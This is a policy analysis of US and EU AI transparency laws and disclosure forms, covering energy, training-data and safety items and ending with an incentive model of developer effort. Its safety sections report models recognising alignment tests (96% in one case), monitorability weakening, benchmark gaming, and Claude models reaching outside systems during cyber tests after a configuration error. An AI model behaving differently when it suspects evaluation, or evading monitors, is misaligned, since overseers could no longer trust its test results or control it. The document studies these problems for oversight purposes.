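Senator James Lankford and co-sponsors Chris Coons, Katie Britt and Brian Schatz, who had compared system cards to nutrition labels, introduced a bill on 24 September 2026. Targeted News Service, which carried Lankford's press release, gives its name as the AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA). *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026) summarises it as requiring public disclosure of user data, safeguards and risks. The FTC would enforce it, as with H.R. 8094, and Gold reports that it would apply only to certain AI companies.

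As Walter describes ASTA, two of its three subjects are about safety, so safety would share this form with fewer other subjects than it would the form in H.R. 8094. He does not mention energy or computing power in his summary. "User data" could mean the data that a company collects from its customers, which is only part of one data item in H.R. 8094. A novelist could not learn from that whether a developer had trained on her books. Press coverage of the launch does not make clear whether ASTA would also require a summary of training data.

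ASTA's safety items may well concern harm to individual users more than catastrophe. According to Sen. Britt's office, the senators wrote in earlier letters to AI companies that system cards should become more responsive to "user risks" and that companies should publicly disclose new developments in security and user safety.

Neither transparency bill has much time left. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the House bill as still in the Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it has been since the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

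A different Senate proposal, the RISE Act, would also combine training data with safety information. According to VentureBeat, developers would list their training data and evaluation methods in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. If developers would lose that protection by answering vaguely, this could give them a stronger reason to answer the hard items well than a small risk of an FTC investigation would. VentureBeat also warns that customers' security teams would need proof that redactions protected real intellectual property and did not hide vulnerabilities.

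### State laws that keep data and severe risk apart

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*, it applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. The law sets no minimum size for developers and covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Besides the contents already described, developers must explain how the datasets relate to the system's purpose, how they processed the data, and whether they used synthetic data. Systems used solely for security testing, for operating aircraft, or for national defence are exempt.

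AB 2013 has no penalties, no enforcement provisions and no explicit exemption for trade secrets. A developer that fears revealing too much therefore has a reason to keep its summary vague, and faces no specific fine for doing so. This suggests that data items may not be as easy to disclose as assumed, because a company that can easily list its sources may still not want to publish the list.

The laws on severe risk cover far fewer companies and carry heavier penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish transparency reports as well as the framework on catastrophic risk. According to Alston & Bird, the reports cover intended uses, supported languages and third-party evaluations. This law therefore also mixes easy and hard items, since listing the languages a model supports takes minutes. Developers must also report critical safety incidents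 within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

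A large developer in California now describes its training data in one document, under AB 2013, and its severe risks in others, under SB 53. Comparing these documents would not show whether developers disclose safety information more carefully when it is kept separate. If a developer's safety framework were more careful than its data summary, the fines under SB 53 could explain the difference just as well as the separation. The comparison would also exclude most developers covered by AB 2013, because they are too small for SB 53 to require a safety framework from them.

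Members of Congress have proposed other bills that cover only training data. The CLEAR Act would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model, and the Register would keep a public database of the notices, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026). It would also apply to models already on the market. The TRAIN Act, as The Fashion Law describes it, would not use a general form. Instead, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used her work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had used the work unless it proved otherwise. Either bill would be more useful to the novelist than a paragraph on a combined label, and neither would take up space on a form that also covers safety.

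### Proposals on energy

American lawmakers have generally dealt with AI's energy use in separate bills. In 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had two AI disclosure bills before the California Assembly, AB 222 and AB 412. AB 412 would have required developers to record the copyrighted works they trained on and answer rights holders' questions within seven days. The Fashion Law reports that AB 412 did not get out of committee that year. AB 222 also stalled.

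Senator Ed Markey's Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have commissioned a federal study of AI's environmental effects and had NIST set up a voluntary system for reporting them. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have developers send information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems, but the department would assess the models' safety, not their electricity use. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) describes a programme for evaluating risks to national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

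H.R. 8094 covers biological weapons but not energy, even though energy is easier to measure. In this bill and in AB 222, from which legislators cut the model figures, opposition and the sponsors' interests seem to have mattered more than ease of measurement, at least in deciding what to keep.

| Rule | Subjects | Audience | Status in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | Training data, risks, computing power | Public and FTC | House bill | FTC, under existing penalties |
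| ASTA | User data, safeguards, risks | Public | Senate bill | FTC |
| RISE Act | Training data, evaluation methods | Public | Not law | Protection from lawsuits depends on disclosure |
| AB 2013 (California) | Training data | Public | In force | No specific penalties |
| SB 53 (California) | Severe risk | Public; state receives incident reports | In force | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
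| RAISE Act (New York) | Severe risk | Public; state receives incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Severe risk | Public; state receives incident reports | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Includes annual independent audits from 2028 |
| TRAIN Act | Training data | Copyright owners with a subpoena | House bill | Courts presume use if a developer does not comply |
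| AB 222 (California), spring 2025 text | Energy | Public | Shelved in August 2025 | Never in force |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Energy and other environmental effects | Voluntary reporting system | Lapsed in January 2025 | None, because reporting was voluntary |

### Whether a federal form would replace the state ones

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that AI companies have asked for a federal transparency rule so they can follow one set of requirements instead of several from states such as California, New York and Colorado. Beyer told the same outlet that he wanted to avoid both the "heavy-touch EU AI Act" and "the Wild West". But his bill, H.R. 8094, would not give companies a single set of requirements, because it has no provision overriding state law. A large developer in California would have to meet the federal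 requirements as well as AB 2013 and SB 53.

A draft from two other House members would go much further. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If courts decided that AB 2013 was such a law, developers would still have to disclose catastrophic risks, but California could no longer make them describe their training data. The usual worry is the opposite, that training-data disclosure will displace safety disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want Congress to set a minimum standard that states can add to, which would protect the state disclosures but leave companies with more paperwork.

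That extra paperwork could provide a good test of crowding out. If H.R. 8094 became law alongside SB 53, the same developer would have to describe the same model's risks twice, once alongside disclosures about training data and computing power and once without them. Researchers could compare the two accounts without differences in care between companies affecting the result. However, a sensible developer would put everything in one system card and use it for both laws, which would leave researchers without separate accounts to compare.

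## What it takes to measure and check each kind of item

Anyone comparing two accounts of the same model's risks needs a way to tell which is better. For two energy figures this is fairly simple, because the better one is closer to what the meters recorded. The usual explanation for the difference is that safety is hard to measure, but that phrase runs together four properties of an item:

- whether the answer has an agreed unit
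- whether an outsider can check it
- what the developer loses by revealing it
- whether more work makes the answer better

Without a unit of measurement, drafters cannot write a short field that lets readers compare companies. A developer risks little by being careless with an answer nobody can check. A developer with a lot to lose from disclosure may blur or omit even a fact it could look up in a minute. When one item crowds out another by taking staff time from it, what matters most is how much that time would have improved the second answer, because losing it does no harm otherwise.

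| Property | Energy | Training data | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Yes, but companies count different things | For quantity, but not for rights or quality | None that covers the whole subject |
| Outside check | Approximate, with records of chip use | Very limited without the dataset | Limited even with access to company evidence |
| Cost of revealing | Modest | High | High for the evidence, low for the verdict |
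| Value of more work | Falls quickly | Lasts until the list is complete | Lasts, but may never settle the question |

### Energy used in training

A developer that owns its data centre can read its meters. Anyone else can estimate the energy of a training run from three quantities:

energy = chip-hours × power per chip × data-centre overhead

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. An overhead of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other needs add 20% to the computers' electricity use.

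A training run of 5×10^25 FLOP is five times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If each chip performs 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, the run needs 1.25×10^11 chip-seconds, or 34.7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish it in about 72 days. The run would use about 54,000 megawatt-hours at 1.3 kilowatts per chip and an overhead factor of 1.2, or about 27,000 megawatt-hours at 0.7 kilowatts and a factor of 1.1.

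Two careful people could reach these two answers for the same run. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts by itself, while 1.3 kilowatts is closer to its share of a whole server, including the ordinary processors, memory and fans. The choice between these power figures accounts for most of the gap, since the two overheads differ by only 9%.

The developer also has to decide what counts as training. If failed runs and early experiments used as many chip-hours as the final run, including them would double the higher figure to 108,000 megawatt-hours, four times the lowest figure. The EU's Form asks for at least two significant figures, but a reader will usually learn more from the developer's description of its method than from the second significant figure.

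A regulator could settle most of these disagreements with a page of rules, because they are about definitions. An official who knows the chip-hours can also redo the arithmetic. The *Model Documentation Form* gives an example of 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s, or 14.4 million chip-hours. With records like these, an official would easily catch a developer that understated its energy use tenfold, but probably not by 30%. An outsider without the records would have to guess the chips' speed as well. If the chips in the example managed only 3×10^14 operations per second, the run would need a third more chip-hours and a third more energy.

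Publishing the energy figure gives competitors a rough idea of how much computation went into the model, because they can work backwards from megawatt-hours to chip-hours to operations. Their estimate would have the same twofold uncertainty as anyone else's, so this secret is less valuable than a list of data sources. Once the developer has its meter readings, another month of staff time would hardly change the figure.

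### Energy used per query

A model uses energy once for training and again each time it answers a request. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In August, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours.

These figures don't show that Gemini was the more efficient system. Altman's is an average, which a few very long answers would raise, but they would barely affect Google's median. Google counted the AI chips, their supporting processors and memory, idle reserve machines, and the data centre's overhead. It calculated that counting only the active AI chips would give 0.10 watt-hours, less than half its published figure. Altman did not explain what his number covered. Both figures also predate the models and agents that people use in late 2026, and an agent that works for hours on one request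 doesn't fit easily into a per-query figure.

Outside estimates are higher. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) estimated the energy use of 39 models for Bundesdruckerei, a German company that supplies the public sector. The estimates ranged from 0.647 to 40.6 watt-hours per query, with a median of 1.788. Even the lowest is nearly twice Altman's figure and almost three times Google's.

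This does not show that the companies understated their energy use. Dalerci and colleagues gave the models German documents to summarise, questions to answer and topics to extract, and summaries used more energy because they were longer. A typical chatbot request may be much shorter. The researchers also had no meters, so they estimated energy use with EcoLogits, a tool that works from a model's number of parameters and the length of its output. When a developer does not disclose the number of parameters, the tool assumes one, and any error carries over into the energy estimate. The researchers therefore describe their results as comparative estimates, not complete measurements.

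A form could make companies' answers comparable by specifying the task, the equipment to count, and whether to report a median or an average. Legislators may argue about which rules are best, but they could choose some without waiting for a scientific discovery.

### Training data

A developer can count its training data in tokens, documents or hours of video, and can list its sources. But no count can show whether the developer had a right to use the data. A developer that trained a model on a trillion pirated tokens would report the same number as one that used a trillion licensed tokens.

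Outsiders can do little to check a developer's list of training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, even when someone tries to extract it. The same passage may also appear in several sources, so if a model reproduces a paragraph from a novel, the developer may have trained it on the novel or only on reviews that quoted it.

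Checking a data disclosure means checking both that the developer used everything it listed and that it left nothing out. Researchers can sometimes test whether the listed texts were used by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them with those it assigns to similar texts that were not in the training data. Omissions are very difficult to detect, as Shen and colleagues point out, for someone who does not already know which texts to test. For example, a publisher can look for signs of its own books, but not of a private collection it has never heard of.

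Some facts about data leave no trace in the model, so questioning a chatbot will not reveal whether people consented to the use of their messages or what the workers who labelled the data earned. Shen and colleagues suggest that challenges to disclosures about these facts may have to come from data workers, vendors or customers who know that the company's account is false.

A training-data item can be easy to answer but hard to check. It can also be the riskiest item to answer honestly. If a developer names a source, the source's owner may ask whether the developer paid for it, and may have the basis for a copyright claim. Competitors also learn which collections are worth buying. Energy figures carry much less of either risk. A vague data summary is therefore poor evidence that the developer lacked time, because its lawyers may have spent weeks wording it to limit these risks.

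A developer can improve its answer about training data with more work until its list of the data is complete. After that, how much readers learn depends on how much the developer has to reveal. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from several kinds of access to it. The narrowest kind would let someone submit a document and be told only whether it was in the training data. That would answer the novelist's question without the developer having to publish the whole list. It would work better for a whole book than for a short phrase, which might appear in thousands of documents. A developer might also worry that competitors would submit enough documents to work out its sources.

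### What a capability test can show

A safety answer must cover what a model can do, what level of ability its developer considers dangerous, and how well its safeguards work. Developers measure ability with capability tests, giving a model tasks and counting how many it completes. The score is meaningful only for that test. A score of 60% in biology does not indicate the same level of danger as 60% in hacking, and neither can be converted into a probability that someone will get hurt.

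The closest thing to a general unit is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In January METR (2026) published a note by one of the measure's main authors, who warned that people overstate its precision and mistake it for how long an AI can work independently. The author still defended the core results, because time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months and a change that large should show up even on a rough scale.

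The tasks themselves can also distort the result. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection it uses for these measurements, have public solutions. Models have probably seen some of those solutions in training, and may remember answers they could not have worked out. It is unclear how many of the tasks with public solutions are among the 97 that the article says METR used in its benchmark. More broadly, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks which found that, overall, they did a poor job of measuring what they were meant to measure.

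To set an upper limit on a model's abilities, a test also needs tasks that the model fails. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set such a limit. It would have had to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

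A model that completes a dangerous task in a safety test has shown that it can do it. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time. A developer can make its model look safer by testing it badly, which is one reason a single score is not enough for a safety item.

### Thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide how to act on capability results. A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take further precautions. It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one, even though thresholds look precise.

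Anthropic tracks how much its models speed up AI research, since a rapid speed-up could leave little time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

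The public sentence contained nothing false, but a reader would have taken it as reassurance, and the evidence needed to judge it was in a document they could not see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

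METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

These safety estimates are harder to use than the energy figures, although their range is not much wider. The highest is 2.6 times the lowest, compared with a twofold gap between the two energy figures. The energy figures clearly differ because of the power assigned to each chip, so readers can choose the assumption that suits their purpose. Choosing between 1.1 and 2.9 is much harder because it requires a view about which benchmarks reflect real research. The choice also matters more, since 1.1 means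 AI research is going at almost its old pace and 2.9 means it is going nearly three times as fast.

### Safeguards and incidents

Developers can test safeguards by trying to get past them. They can also count the incidents their models have caused, but the count depends on how hard they look.

For example, on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million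 transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The extra work made the answer more reliable, but it came only after the count had risen from three to four. A company that had stopped after the first scan would have published a lower number and looked slightly safer. A form that requires only the number of incidents would favour companies that search less. If it also required companies to report how many records they had searched and how, readers could at least tell whether a count of three came from a careful or a careless search.

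Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. When the company eventually noticed the gap, it revised its past assessment of that risk. A form completed during those months could have described the safeguard in good faith and still been wrong. An electricity meter can fail too, but people would normally notice a sudden drop to zero, whereas a safeguard that has stopped working may look the same for months as one that nobody has tried to get past.

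### Tests that a model may recognise

The hardest safety question is whether a model would act against its operators if it had the chance. Developers look for this misalignment by putting a model in situations where it could misbehave and observing what it does. The results are less informative if the model suspects it is being tested.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. If it were just as suspicious during ordinary work, its test results might still be a good guide to how it behaves in use. But a developer that reports good behaviour in such tests has to explain why that behaviour would continue when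 the model thinks the consequences are real.

METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Training could also have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on investigations with METR, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

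The UK institute's researchers also study how well monitors, which are often other AI models, can catch an agent doing something it should not. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Better models may make safety tests less informative, even though they don't affect the accuracy of electricity meters. A company that puts the same effort into its safety answer every year could therefore produce a weaker answer each time.

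### How a developer argues that risk is low

Because no test settles the matter, developers combine many pieces of evidence into an argument. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed examples. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, most of which describe in words how likely something is. One is that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, and they concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training process for the current models, and its tests of those models. Anthropic calls the problem "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

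Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each of the four pieces of evidence halved the odds that the model was misaligned. If they were fully independent, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. If they all depended on the same assumption, such as that the model did not recognise the tests, together they might do little more than halve the odds. An outsider checking the conclusion has to work out how much the four overlap, as well as whether each is true. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

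A long argument of this kind improves with work. In May METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. Such revisions take staff time, but they give readers better reasons to believe or doubt the conclusion, even if it stays the same. If a developer spent that time on another item, readers would lose those reasons and might not notice.

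### What outside reviewers could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much work it takes to check a safety answer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

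The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore agree with a METR reviewer that the risk was low but have a quite different idea of what was keeping it down.

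METR's later study of research speed went much further. Lorica reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The team still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

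Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help competitors and might make the race between them more dangerous. But the redactions leave the public with much the same problem as training data does, where the most informative answer is also the one a company has most reason to keep secret. Full publication would not have settled the argument, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it.

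Companies can avoid redactions on this scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. Except where METR noted otherwise, they redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Companies may be more willing to release evidence about misbehaving agents than about how quickly they are improving their models.

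Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying safety claims, because most of them are too general to prove or disprove. She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This is a good argument for safety items that require test results, methods and examples before a verdict. Such items also cost more to answer. Eleven weeks of outside investigation for every model would be a lot to ask of a small developer, and there may not be enough qualified investigators to do it for large developers.

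### Blank fields and vague answers

A developer that does not want to reveal its energy use can leave the field blank or write "N/A", and most developers leave training energy out of their public documents. But a missing number is easy to see, and an official with the chip records can test a number that a developer does enter.

A developer can always fill in a safety field by writing that it tested the model extensively, put strong safeguards in place and considers the remaining risk low. An official who has only the form cannot tell whether that answer summarises months of good work or just took an afternoon to write. If an energy item took time away from the safety evaluations, the developer would probably still complete the safety field but with a weaker argument, which is much harder to detect than a missing number.

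Judging whether a developer has answered even a factual question is harder than it sounds. Dalerci and colleagues checked public documents for 39 models against 21 questions, mostly about matters such as model size, training data and energy, and gave each answer zero, one or two points. Their scores differed from those of an automated system using the same sources on 27.4% of the items, and still differed on 16.2% after the researchers corrected scores and wrote more detailed scoring notes. None of the questions required judging whether an argument for a model's safety was convincing, which two inspectors would probably disagree about more often.

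## How developers divide effort between easy and hard items

A developer filling in a form usually knows which answers an official can check and which the official must take on trust. The standard economic model of this situation, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), predicts that a stronger reward for an easily measured task will draw effort away from a task that is hard to measure, if the two compete for the same time and attention. They may not compete in a large AI company with separate teams for energy and safety.

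### The multitask model

In the model, a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, wants an agent, such as a worker or a developer, to do several things. The principal can measure some results well and others badly or not at all, and it can reward only what it can measure.

The main example is a dispute over paying schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests.

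If the neglected task is important enough, the best policy may be to pay a flat wage and not reward the measurable task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. A builder rewarded for finishing on time might rush details that the homeowner can't measure. Commercial construction contracts often do include this reward, because the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality.

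A regulator that wants more safety work can reward that work more or reward competing work less. If it can't tell a good safety answer from a bad one, it might do better to reduce the reward for the energy item.

In the model, people may do some work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect teachers to teach some higher-level thinking even if nobody pays them extra. Many safety researchers chose their jobs because they worry about AI, so developers would probably do some safety work even if no form required it.

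### A worked example

Suppose a developer puts effort e1 into an energy item and effort e2 into a safety item, at a total cost of

½(e1² + e2²) + c·e1·e2

The squares mean that each extra hour on an item costs more than the one before, because staff get tired or the developer must take people off other work. The number c describes how work on one item affects the cost of the other. Time spent on energy raises the cost of safety work if c is positive and lowers it if c is negative.

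The developer gains b1 for each unit of effort on energy and b2 for each unit on safety. The gain might be a lower risk of a fine, a better reputation or, for safety work, fewer accidents. The developer keeps adding effort to each item until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

b1 = e1 + c·e2

b2 = e2 + c·e1

Solving these equations for safety effort gives

e2 = (b2 − c·b1) / (1 − c²)

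This holds if c is between −1 and 1 and the developer puts some effort into both items. The table shows the effect of raising the energy reward from 1 to 1.5 while the safety reward stays at 1.

| c | Energy effort, b1 = 1 | Energy effort, b1 = 1.5 | Safety effort, b1 = 1 | Safety effort, b1 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

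When c is 0.5, the higher energy reward halves safety effort. Total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.67, so the developer may look more diligent. When c is zero, safety effort stays the same, and when c is −0.5 it rises by a sixth.

The loss is worse if the reward for safety is small, as it may be when officials can't recognise a good answer. Suppose that reward, b2, is only 0.5 and c is 0.5. On a form about safety alone, the developer would put 0.5 units of effort into safety. Adding an energy item with a reward of 1 would cut that to zero.

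A regulator could keep safety effort steady by raising the safety reward along with the energy reward. With c at 0.5, the safety reward would have to rise half as much as the energy reward. But the regulator can't reward good safety work unless it can recognise it, which was the original difficulty.

This example probably overstates the danger from an ordinary energy item, because it assumes that more energy work always earns more. A form usually requires a figure and a short account of the method, and a developer gains little from further work once it has supplied them. Suppose the energy item takes a fixed 0.2 units of effort, c is 0.5 and the safety reward is 1. Safety effort then falls only from 1 to 0.9, and a larger fine for leaving the energy field blank would not reduce it further. A public star rating for energy efficiency is closer to the original example, because a developer can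 keep working towards another star.

### When energy and safety work compete

When one small team prepares all of a developer's answers, c is likely to be positive, especially if the answers are all due at the same time and the team can't spread the work over the year.

At a company with separate facilities and evaluation teams, c should be close to zero for most of the work. But the same lawyers may have to approve both answers. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare reports for their transparency index, and up to two more on request, which allowed time to gather information from different teams and vet it for release. Overloaded lawyers might shorten a safety answer so they could approve it quickly. That would make the disclosure worse without changing which tests the evaluators ran.

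Shared records can make c negative. A log of how long each chip ran helps a developer estimate its energy use and count the operations that determine whether stricter safety rules apply. A searchable index of the training data is even more useful to a safety team. Evaluators can use it to check whether a test's questions were in the data, in which case the model may have memorized the answers. They can also use it to look for dangerous material, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious.

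One investigation of a safety incident could supply the reports that several laws require, although staff would have to write the first report while still trying to contain the problem. New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's usual one and applies a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* adds that California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

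The value of c therefore depends on which items are on the form. Training-data records and safety records overlap enough that requiring one might improve the other. Energy records and safety records overlap less, because nobody can tell from a meter reading what a model can do. For energy and safety, c is probably slightly positive at small developers and close to zero at large ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also favours separate teams. They considered an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The employer does best to make only one worker responsible for each task, with one worker taking the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other taking those that are hardest to measure. It can then reward the first worker strongly without causing her to neglect tasks that are hard to measure. The EU Code of Practice similarly puts energy in the Model Documentation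 Form and severe risk in the Model Report. But a regulator can only separate the documents, and the company decides who works on them.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the worker with the hard tasks has weaker incentives and does less work than the other. Giving energy reporting and safety work to different people might stop the reporting from taking time away from safety, but it would not give anyone a stronger reason to do safety work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that employers can separate tasks less freely than their model assumes, because the same worker often controls both speed and quality. A safety evaluator, for example, decides both how quickly and how thoroughly to run a test, so a tight deadline could make the test worse even if the form had no energy item.

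### Writing about safety and working on it

"Safety effort" can mean testing a model and fixing its faults, or writing about that work. A form rewards the writing directly and the testing and fixing only indirectly. Even a form only about safety could reduce safety work, because an evaluator who spends a week condensing results for a regulator isn't running tests that week.

Having to explain why a risk is acceptable can also improve a developer's safety work, because the developer may discover that it never ran the test its argument depends on. It is more likely to discover this if someone will challenge the explanation, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report.

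An energy item on the form could affect a company's safety answer differently from its safety testing. If the item takes up a compliance officer's time, the safety answer may get worse while the model remains just as safe. Another company might move evaluators from testing to help write the safety answer, which may then look excellent while the testing suffers. Someone who sees only the finished forms could mistake the second company for the more careful one.

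Boilerplate is standard text that a company can reuse with little change. It is the lawful answer that takes the least effort if a rule requires only some response and an official can't show that a general statement is inadequate. Specific answers also carry legal risks. A developer that describes a weakness in its safeguards gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the problem, but they can make almost no use of a statement that it "takes safety seriously".

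The size of the fine matters if the law might require more than a general statement. Suppose a specific safety answer costs a developer $400,000 more in staff time than a general one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the fine alone would justify the extra work only if the developer expected a more than 40% chance of paying the maximum. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that New York allows $3 million for repeat violations, which would lower the threshold to about 13%. In the EU, where the maximum is at least €15 million, a chance of about 3% would be enough to justify €400,000 of extra work. Reputation, customers and concern about accidents could justify the work even if the developer expected no fine.

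Larger fines won't necessarily produce better answers, though. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the cost of complying with the AI Act gives companies a reason to escape as many requirements as they can, while heavy penalties give them a reason to obey the letter of the law. It calls conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". The penalties it cites, of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, are higher than those for providers of general-purpose models, but the argument applies to those providers too. A large fine for leaving the safety field blank will get developers to fill it in, but it won't make their answers informative unless an official can also penalise poor ones.

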